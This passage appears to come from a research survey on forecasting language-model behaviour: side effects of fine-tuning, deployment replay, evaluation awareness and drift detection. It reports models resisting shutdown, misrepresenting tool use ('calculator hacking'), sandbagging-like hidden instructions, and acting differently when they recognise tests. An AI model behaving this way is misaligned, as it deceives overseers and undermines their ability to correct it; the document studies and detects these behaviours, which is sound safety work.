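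A larger α doesn't solve the problem with Reagan. In a separate test using between 4 and 256 training examples, no value of α brought the forecast above 21.4%. At α = 3 the rate dropped again because the model's answers turned into repetitive nonsense. Four examples worked almost as well as 256, so the method needs little data. But it can't account for the size of the dataset, because an average doesn't reflect how many examples went into it. The forecast for 100 examples would be about the same as for the 8,747 in the actual training run.

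The method did no better at ranking datasets by their effect on safety. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts. Training on each of four datasets raised this rate to between 41.85% and 47.85%, and the method correctly forecast a rise for each. But it ranked the two instruction-following datasets as more harmful than the two code datasets, when the code datasets were in fact more harmful. Across the four, the rank correlation between forecast and actual rates was −0.6.

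*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) studied what else changes when someone adds a direction to a model's activations. Across 67 behaviours and three open models, side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering towards one behaviour could affect a second without the reverse being true. The injection in Data2Behavior probably also has side effects, which the developer could mistake for effects of training.

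On one A100 chip, the panda forecast took 449 seconds, while fine-tuning Qwen3-14B with LoRA took 2,519 seconds (42 minutes). The saving was larger for Gemma-3-12B, where the forecast took 708 seconds and fine-tuning took 7,371. A developer who already suspected a side effect involving pandas could train the model and measure the rate. The method would be more useful for much larger training runs, but Wang, Xu and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters.

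### Which prompts will show the effect

Li and colleagues predicted which prompts would draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. They averaged the base model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from this average. The test prompts came from real chatbot conversations, filtered to those that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. After fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, models gave more evil answers to the prompts closest to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

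The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the evilness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. If r is the correlation for single prompts and the noise is independent, the correlation R between such averages satisfies

R² = r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/20).

When r = −0.22, R is already −0.71. The published correlation also comes from each model's best-performing layer, though the pattern held across many layers.

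The distance can't show whether a dataset is harmful. In the main results it depends only on prompts, so correct answers to the same medical questions would give the same distances. It is more useful for choosing test prompts once the developer suspects a side effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted alignment scores for individual prompts. They projected each prompt's activations, recorded before fine-tuning, onto 150 random directions and fitted a regression from these projections to the scores measured after fine-tuning. The regression explained 22% to 52% of the variance in the scores. Because fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model, the method can extend a few measurements to new prompts but can't replace the training run.

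The amount of training matters as well as its content. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that misalignment usually rises logarithmically as training loss falls, so each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment. A model could therefore keep becoming more misaligned after its loss curve looks flat, and a forecast based on the dataset alone would not account for this.

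### Training a model to make the forecast

A language model can also forecast how it would answer after fine-tuning. The simplest way is to put some training examples in the prompt and ask the test question, which assumes that learning from a prompt resembles fine-tuning. This works badly for side effects. Training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment, but putting the same examples in the prompt does not.

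Researchers have trained models to forecast these side effects. They fine-tune a model on a dataset and record its answers to unrelated questions. They then train a separate copy, the forecaster, to give the same answers after seeing only a few examples from the dataset. One experiment used slightly harmful advice in 100 fields, such as careers and finance. The researchers trained the forecaster on 50 of these fields, pairing each fine-tuning field with each test field to make 2,500 pairs. They used the remaining pairs, in which at least one field was new, to test whether it could predict how evil the answers would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

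With Qwen3-4B, the forecaster had smaller errors than every baseline. The strongest baselines used real answers from fine-tuned models but mixed up which fields they belonged to. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the forecaster did worse than these baselines, largely because its predicted scores were poorly calibrated. It also had little to learn, since the choice of fine-tuning field hardly affected that model's answers.

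This success covers only predictable effects. Anyone who has seen several kinds of bad advice make a model worse could guess the same about another kind. A test of a more surprising effect used a model fine-tuned to give former German names for cities that are now Polish. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, it answered Poland and Germany, respectively. The untrained model predicted Ukraine and Russia, and the trained forecaster predicted Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers could not reproduce truly surprising side effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they did not test the method on such effects.

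*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models have special insight into their own behaviour. Twelve models predicted their own rates of behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking under different conditions. When they were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. When they were given the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's rates better than any of its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.53.

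These predictions concern current behaviour, which should be easier to predict than behaviour after training. If the same holds for fine-tuning, the forecaster doesn't need to be a copy of the model being fine-tuned, and a stronger model might do better. Self-reports were also biased, as models estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

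Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but fitting the predictor also changed the system being identified, so the tuned models' predictions partly described their behaviour before tuning. The experiment with advice avoids this by keeping the forecaster separate from the model the developer will train. According to Ye and colleagues, "Alignment forecasting", a September 2026 LessWrong post by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, also trains specialised models to predict side effects.

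### Reading the dataset

The largest test of forecasts from the data alone is a collection of 6,575 small datasets that Ye and colleagues released in 2026. Most contain 150 examples, and fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on each one produces one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user or speaking as if from the nineteenth century. Many read like ordinary fine-tuning data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

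Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets from a sample of 64 and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They excluded four researchers who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions. They also gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the datasets produced several behaviours, so the main scoring counts any of them as correct, while the stricter scoring counts only the target.

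| Forecaster | Any behaviour produced | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The third row follows from the finding that 67% of the sampled datasets made the model resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited, because when it missed the target it usually answered "resisting shutdown". It was right in about two thirds of these cases (29 of the 43 percentage points), roughly what always giving that answer would achieve. Under the stricter scoring, which removes this advantage, GPT-5.6 Sol still did much better than the researchers.

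Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously met with disclaimers or refusals. If so, much of this side effect would appear after fine-tuning on almost any dataset, as with the fall in the New York rate. A benchmark could separate this general effect from the effect of a particular dataset by comparing each fine-tuned model with a control fine-tuned on ordinary data, instead of with the original model.

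The researchers had access to all 150 examples but first saw only ten, and expanded the list in 35% of trials. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so a longer review might be more accurate. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, which suggests they could tell when a dataset was hard.

The researchers also struggled most with datasets that were hard for language models. Their accuracy was 24 points above chance on datasets that three versions of GPT-5.6 had all classified correctly, but only 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. The paper's text reverses these two numbers, probably by mistake, since the preceding sentence and the caption of Figure 7 both describe accuracy falling as datasets become more surprising.

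All three versions of GPT-5.6 missed the target for 20% of the datasets in the collection. In a harder task with no list of behaviours, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and none matched for 19% of the datasets. The figures aren't directly comparable, because four guesses give more chances to be right than one. Larger models weren't reliably better, so the remaining errors may not disappear as models improve.

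The benchmark tests which behaviour a dataset produces, not how strongly. A dataset counts as producing a behaviour if the fine-tuned model's score is above the upper end of a 95% interval for the original model's score. Many of the effects are modest. A dataset can also pass this threshold because of noise, since the interval allows for error in the original model's score but not in the fine-tuned model's. If both scores are equally precise, a dataset with no effect would pass about 8% of the time.

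Selecting datasets by a noisy score also makes some effects look larger than they are. Ye and colleagues found that some datasets didn't produce their side effect again after retraining. No reader could have predicted the original effects from the data, and a forecaster who correctly expected no effect would still have lost points.

Most of the effects carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3-14B, and 72% of the datasets significantly raised the behaviour in all five. The share was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for drunk driving. It was 84% for datasets that all three versions of GPT-5.6 had classified correctly, compared with 53% for those that all three had missed.

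One explanation for that gap is that the most surprising effects depend on details of the original model, as subliminal learning usually does. Another is that the surprising datasets have weaker effects, which are harder to see in the data and less likely to reach significance in another model. Comparing datasets with equally strong effects would help distinguish the two.

The results on small models also allow a better test of trained forecasters. They include thousands of surprising side effects that small models can reproduce, which the experiment on fields of advice lacked. A follow-up version covers 18 behaviours.

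### Access, cost and accuracy

The table compares the methods. The costs leave out the time needed to choose a behaviour and write test prompts for it.

| Method | Access | Cost for a new dataset | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto traits or features | Activations | A pass over the data, plus the model's own answers for persona vectors | 90% of variance between feature clusters in one DPO run |
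| Injecting the average activation | Activations | 7 to 12 minutes on one chip | Right direction for three of four preferences, with poor estimates of size |
| Distance from the training prompts | Activations | A pass over the prompts | Correlation of −0.73 with evilness, after averaging over groups of prompts |
| A model trained to forecast | Weights of the forecaster, and dozens of earlier fine-tunes | A few queries | Better than baselines with 4 billion parameters, untested on surprising effects |
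| A language model reading the data | Text only | A few queries | 57% on the target behaviour, against 12.5% by chance |

A customer fine-tuning a closed model can use the last two methods directly, but would have to run the others on an open model instead. The transfer results suggest that this could work for many datasets, but less often for the surprising ones.

Of these methods, only reading the data can propose a behaviour nobody has thought of, as in the task with four free guesses. The others mostly need the developer to name the trait or supply the test questions, though feature clusters also cover concepts that nobody chose in advance. For a small fine-tuning run, it is probably sensible to ask several language models for possible side effects, train the model, and measure everything on the combined list. Errors about the size of an effect would then matter less, because the developer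 would be using the forecasts to choose what to measure.

Before a large run, the developer could use the forecasts to choose which data to test first in a short run. None of these methods has reliably predicted a behaviour rate without training, so a low forecast isn't a good reason to skip the measurement.

### Why side effects happen

With a tested theory of side effects, we could tell when these forecasts are likely to fail. Ye and colleagues list several explanations of side effects from the literature, and each suggests a different forecasting method.

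According to the persona selection account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning changes which one it plays. Fine-tuning on wrong car advice can then lead the model to suggest bank robbery, because both fit a malicious character. The account predicts that many bad behaviours will become more common together, and that the apparent intent behind the training answers will matter more than their subject. A forecaster should therefore ask what kind of assistant would have written the data.

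The best evidence for this comes from a control in the original work on insecure code, described in *Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment*. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for teaching purposes. Code that had seemed malicious now looked like a helpful answer. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is also consistent with this account.

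Li and colleagues argue instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, which should be strongest on similar prompts. Besides the distance results, they cite an experiment in which they rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. Models trained on the advice versions became more misaligned, and using code instead of advice cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Their account predicts this result, because the standard test questions resemble requests for advice.

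They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but −0.08 with the evil prompt. This is good evidence against a version of the persona account in which the model turns evil everywhere. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the training data also determine when the persona appears, because evilness would also decline with distance under that version. The second version also fits the results of Dubiński and colleagues, whose models became misaligned mainly on prompts that resembled the training data.

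Similarity to the training prompts also does more to explain which prompts show a side effect than what the side effect is. A model trained on wrong car advice could have generalised by becoming careless or ignorant, and similarity doesn't explain why it became malicious instead. Both accounts may therefore be right. The character implied by the training data would determine how the model's behaviour changes, and similarity would determine which prompts show the change.

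*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mathematical explanation, based on the roughly linear structure of language models' log-probabilities. Each example may be slightly correlated with some behaviour, and these correlations can add up over a dataset even if no example is about that behaviour. Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying tendencies already latent in the model rather than transmitting new information.

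A calculation with invented numbers shows why a reader could miss this. Suppose each example shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between examples. After N independent examples, the total shift is about 0.001N, with a standard deviation of 0.02√N. For ten examples, that is 0.01 ± 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. For 5,000 examples, it is 5 ± 1.4, enough to raise a rate of 5% to nearly 90%. Reading a sample closely would therefore hardly help, and a forecaster would have to score every example and add up the scores.

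If this account is right, a random half of the dataset should have about half the effect in log-odds, and shuffling the examples should make little difference. The account does not easily explain Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, where two kinds of number lists had an effect only in combination.

The effect of LoRA adapter size also differs between studies. Feng and colleagues found far more transfer of a hidden preference with the smallest adapter than with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* reports that transfer instead grew with adapter size for DPO on ordinary preference pairs selected by a log-linear score. Subliminal effects may therefore have more than one mechanism.

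Ye and colleagues suggest using their collection to test such theories. Retraining on random halves of each dataset would test the addition account, and rewriting the requests to give the answers an innocent purpose would test the persona account. Checking whether the side effects fade on prompts further from the data would test the similarity account. Datasets with 150 examples are small enough to make all three tests practical, but each condition would need several seeds, since some of the original effects disappeared when they trained on the same data again.

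## Predicting behaviour on deployment inputs and detecting drift

After release, the developer needs to know how the model will respond to inputs that nobody has tested. The system is now the deployed model, whose weights are fixed and whose state is the conversation so far. In theory, a black-box predictor could learn this whole system from its outputs. The methods that work in practice make narrower predictions, such as whether an answer is correct or how often a behaviour will occur. They also assume that users will get the same system the developer tested and give it similar inputs.

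### A smaller state for a conversation

The text of a conversation can run to thousands of tokens, which is too large a state for a useful predictor. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a smaller one using only the model's outputs. They arranged these in an extended logit matrix. Each row is a history, meaning the text so far. Each column combines a future, meaning a possible continuation, with a token that might come after it. The entry for history h, future f and token z is

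L(z | h, f) = ln P(z | h, f) − average of ln P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′.

A complete row contains everything needed to generate text after that history. If the matrix has low rank, most rows are weighted sums of a few others.

For example, suppose a model can only produce the tokens "yes" and "no". The two entries for each future are then plus and minus half the log-odds of "yes", so one number per future gives both. The table gives invented log-odds.

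| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| History 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| History 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The last row is half of the first row plus the second, so the matrix has rank 2. Suppose a customer has tested histories 1 and 2 on every future, but history 3 only on futures 1 and 2. The weights on the first two rows must satisfy 2v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1, so v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 1. The predicted logits for history 3 are then 0.5 × (−1) + 1 = 0.5 on future 3 and 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −1.5 on future 4, or "yes" rates of 62% and 18%. Combining the probabilities with the same weights would wrongly give 87% for future 3, because the relation holds only on the logit scale.

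Real models have this structure only approximately. Golowich's team built matrices with up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures for five models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, σᵢ ≈ C i^(−α), with α = 0.54 for OLMo-7b. When α is above 0.5, the squares of these values have a finite sum, so a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes. Below 0.5, the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1b had α = 0.37, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

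The fixed rank may still be very large. The average error of a rank-d approximation to OLMo2-1b fell as about d^(−0.1) (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*), so halving the error takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times the rank.

The team also used the linear relations to generate text. They expressed a Wikipedia passage as a weighted sum of scrambled, meaningless passages, then produced a continuation by querying the model only on the scrambled ones. The resulting output distribution was closer to the model's own than an earlier checkpoint's was. But they needed queries on the original passage to calculate the weights, so the method did not predict behaviour on an untested prompt. The relations are similar across models, which suggests that a different model could supply the weights, but the team left that experiment to future work.

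### The equivalent state-space model and its learning theorem

Low logit rank is equivalent to a kind of state-space model called an input-switched affine network, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the time-varying version, a vector x with d entries summarises the text so far. The network draws the next token z(t) from the distribution

softmax(B(t) x(t − 1)),

where softmax converts logits into probabilities, and then updates the state:

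x(t) = A(z(t), t) x(t − 1).

Every token has its own matrix A, so this is a linear system whose coefficients switch with the input. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model can be written in this form with d state variables exactly when its logit matrix has rank at most d at every position in the text. This rank plays the same role as the rank of the Hankel matrix for an ordinary linear system.

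The small example shows why a low rank gives a linear update. If we add the same token to all three histories, the new third row is still 0.5 times the first row plus the second, because everything that can follow the token was already part of the original histories' futures. The weights (0.5, 1) therefore work as the state, and rewriting the extended histories in a new basis changes these weights linearly.

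The team's October 2025 paper also gives an efficient algorithm for learning such a network, but only for models whose rank is exactly d. Golowich and colleagues extended this in December 2025 to models with approximately low rank. Their algorithm can submit any text and receives the exact logits for the next token. If the model's logits are close enough on average to a rank-d matrix, the algorithm produces, with high probability, a copy within a chosen total variation distance of the original. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event, so at a distance of 0.01, the rate of a behaviour in the copy's generated text is within one percentage point of the rate in the original's.

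The algorithm needs logits because even a model of rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples alone.

The guarantee has three limits for a developer:

- It covers the average over the model's own distribution of text. At a distance of 0.01, the copy could be completely wrong about prompts that make up 1% of that text, which might include the trigger for a hidden behaviour.
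- It requires the approximation error to fall faster than d^(−9.5) as the rank grows, whereas the measured rate was about d^(−0.1).
- The bound on the number of queries is impractically large. It grows as T¹³d⁴V⁴/ε⁴, for texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and a distance of ε. For ten-token texts, a vocabulary of 100,000, a rank of 100 and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10⁴⁵ queries, before constants and logarithmic factors.

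The algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice than this worst case. A simplified version learned a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The copy writes readable but odd sentences, such as one about a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Follow-up questions as measurements

A less ambitious predictor estimates only whether a particular answer is right. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, ask the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They record the probability of "yes" for each question, add a few measures of confidence, and fit a linear classifier to answers already marked right or wrong. Because the classifier learns how these probabilities relate to correctness, it can work even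 on a model that always claims to be confident, as long as the model's probability of "yes" varies with its accuracy.

The team used the same measurements to detect altered models. They gave GPT models hidden instructions to answer questions wrongly or put bugs in code, and trained the classifier to tell these models from normal ones. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

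| Task | Model | Follow-up questions | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness in mathematics (AUROC) | GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Correctness in programming (AUROC) | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Detecting instructions to answer wrongly (accuracy) | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 85% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 93% | 90% |
| Detecting instructions to add bugs (accuracy) | GPT-3.5 | 99% | 95% |
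| | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% |

If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the customer can estimate them by asking each question several times. In one test, using these estimates instead of the actual probabilities lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. A classifier fitted to one set of factual questions also worked on another set, and one fitted to Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.83 on Llama 3 70B.

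The classifier's alarms are less reliable when altered models are rare. If one model in 100 is altered and the classifier is right 93% of the time for both altered and normal models, only about 12% of its alarms are real. Sam and colleagues used instructions to alter the models and trained the classifier on examples of that alteration. Fine-tuning could change both the behaviour of interest and how a model answers the follow-up questions, so a developer would have to test the method again on fine-tuned models.

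### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A test with 1,000 prompts can miss a behaviour that will occur many times in a billion conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such behaviours. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that sending the prompt again would produce the behaviour, rather than just recording whether it did. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate p directly from the model's token probabilities, even when p is far too small for the behaviour to show up in samples. They then extrapolate how the largest p grows with the number of prompts.

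The method assumes that the quantity −ln(−ln p) has an exponential tail, which is common for extreme values. The highest p among n prompts then typically follows

−ln p = c n^(−a).

The constants c and a come from the most dangerous prompts in the test. In an invented example, −ln p for the worst prompt is 12 among 100 prompts and 9 among 1,000, so it shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

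| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 2.2% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no instance of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast the emergence of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts.

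The extrapolation is sensitive to the fitted slope. If −ln p shrank by 20% or 30% for each tenfold increase instead of 25%, the last figure in the table would be 1.0% or 4.6%. The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. If users later discover a new way to get round the model's safeguards, the tail will have a different shape, which the original test would not reveal.

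### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use real conversations as test prompts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades these answers for known types of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the predicted rate of misbehaviour after release. The method needs a finished model, so developers can't use it to choose between datasets before training, but they can use it to find problems before release.

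The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only data from users who allowed it and removed identifying details. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts of the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is high partly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Assuming that each rate would stay the same was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score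 was no better.

The simulation was more useful when a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, beating the unchanged-rate forecast in 8 of 11 cases. It predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. But the developer only learns which changes were large after the release, and a forecast of a large change could be wrong.

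The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates in this test, so any differences come from the simulated environment. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to the change in users' conversations between releases.

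Tools are the hardest part to simulate because the websites and files that the original model used may have changed. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A classifier that compared simulated with real sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code repository and a database of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

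*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could predict misalignment in deployment without access to private conversations. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from the public dataset WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. Outsiders could therefore detect large changes, but they would still need access to the new model before its release.

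Replaying conversations can't replace tests for rare dangers. OpenAI puts the method's detection limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) includes this kind of replay alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Models that recognise tests

Every forecast from a test depends on the model responding to a task the same way during the test and after release. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make those responses differ. In the notation of the state equations, the input u contains both the task and clues about whether the situation is real. If those clues affect the output, a predictor fitted only to tests has no data on the kind of inputs the model will receive after release.

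Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 0.5% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 90% of evaluations and 5% of real conversations. The evaluation then gives a rate of

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%,

while the real rate is

0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%.

More test prompts of the same kind would only make the 0.85% more precise.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn) describes a rise in this awareness from 2% to 20.6%. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled almost all traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real conversations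 therefore seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested, at least in ordinary chat.

A model can behave worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

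Harder test cases could explain this comparison, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that the real rate is always higher, or by measuring only how often the model mentions a test. The prediction would also need to account for what the model treats as the test's objective.

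### Three sources of drift

Even an accurate predictor can become outdated. Drift can come from a long conversation, a change in what users ask, or an unannounced update by the provider. These sources change different parts of the system, and a developer can separate them by measuring the behaviour in different ways.

| Measurement | Long conversations | Change in users' inputs | Silent update |
|---|---|---|---|
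| Fixed prompts, each in a new conversation | No effect | No effect | Can change |
| First answers to real users | No effect | Can change | Can change |
| Late answers in a fixed, scripted conversation | Can change | No effect | Can change |

**In long conversations**, the state changes while the weights and the typical inputs stay the same. In 2025, Vardhan Dongre and colleagues modelled this drift as a random process with a restoring force, much like the fading in the running example. In their experiments, drift usually levelled off, and reminding the model of its goal reduced it.

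A short test can't easily distinguish drift that levels off from drift that continues. Suppose each turn has the same effect as a block of type 2 data in the running example. After five turns, the rate is 6.9% if the shift fades as it does in that example, and 8.0% if it never fades. The first rate levels off at 8.0%, while the second reaches 51% after 30 turns.

Some failures appear only in long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and monitoring for whole sessions. In preliminary experiments on ordinary chat, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

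**Changes in users' inputs.** The overall rate of a behaviour is an average over types of input, so it can change even if the model responds to each type exactly as before. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of medical conversations and 0.1% of others. If medical conversations make up 2% of all conversations, the overall rate is 0.20%. If their share rises to 6%, the rate rises to 0.39%. A predictor with a separate rate for each type can account for this by updating the shares, but it has no rate for a type of input that nobody has tested, such as requests that use a new tool.

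**Silent updates.** A provider might replace a model with a cheaper version, compress its weights or fine-tune it again without telling customers. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin described the problem of detecting this as model equality testing. The customer sends the same prompts to the current service and to a trusted reference, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. One of their tests uses the maximum mean discrepancy,

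MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the reference, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the two distributions are the same, answers are on average as similar across the two groups as within them, and the result is zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the groups and recalculate it many times.

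With about ten answers per prompt, this test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, the answers from 11 of them were distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights. A closed model has no public reference, but customers can save a set of answers when they validate their predictor and compare later answers with those.

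Comparing complete answers can reveal changes that leave a behaviour rate untouched. It can also flag harmless changes, because a significant difference doesn't show whether the model has become worse, so the customer would still have to measure the behaviour again. Sam and colleagues show that a linear classifier could often distinguish models of different sizes almost perfectly from their replies to follow-up questions. Such a classifier could therefore detect a provider that secretly substitutes a smaller model.

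### A running sum of prediction errors

A customer who tests a service every day could compare each result with the forecast separately, but a small, lasting change might never produce a large error on any one day. Engineers and statisticians often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small errors in the same direction. Let e(t) be the measured rate minus the predicted rate on day t, divided by its standard error. The sum is

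S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + e(t) − 0.5),

and it raises an alarm when it exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day stops ordinary noise from building up.

Suppose the predictor gives a rate of 5%, and the customer samples 400 answers to a fixed set of prompts each day. The standard error is 1.09 percentage points. After day 4, the provider changes the model without notice, and the true rate rises to 7%.

| Day | Measured rate | e | S |
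|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.50% | −0.46 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.00% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 4.75% | −0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.25% | 2.06 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 6.25% | 1.15 | 2.21 |
| 7 | 7.50% | 2.29 | 4.01 |
| 8 | 6.75% | 1.61 | 5.11 |

The alarm comes on day 8, four days after the change. No daily error reaches three standard errors, so a single-day rule with that threshold would not yet have raised one. For a smaller change of one standard error, to about 6.1%, the running sum takes about 10 days on average to raise an alarm, and the single-day rule takes about 44.

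If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum raises a false alarm about once every 930 days. But an alarm doesn't show whether the model changed or the forecast was wrong. If the true rate was 5.5% from the start, the alarm would go off after about 38 days on average. The customer should measure the starting rate with many more answers than a daily check uses. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect falls in the rate.

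Because the prompts are fixed, this tests for silent updates. The same sum applied to real conversations would also respond to changes in users' inputs, so a customer who runs both can narrow down the cause. The test would fail if the provider could recognise the prompts and treat them differently, which is much the same problem as evaluation awareness.

### Testing which model a service comes from

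A customer may also want to know which base model a service uses, because the side effects of fine-tuning often depend on it. If the base is an open model, the customer can run preliminary experiments on it. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena developed a provenance test for identifying the base model that needs only black-box access. The test works because fine-tuned models usually still resemble their base model in many of their outputs.

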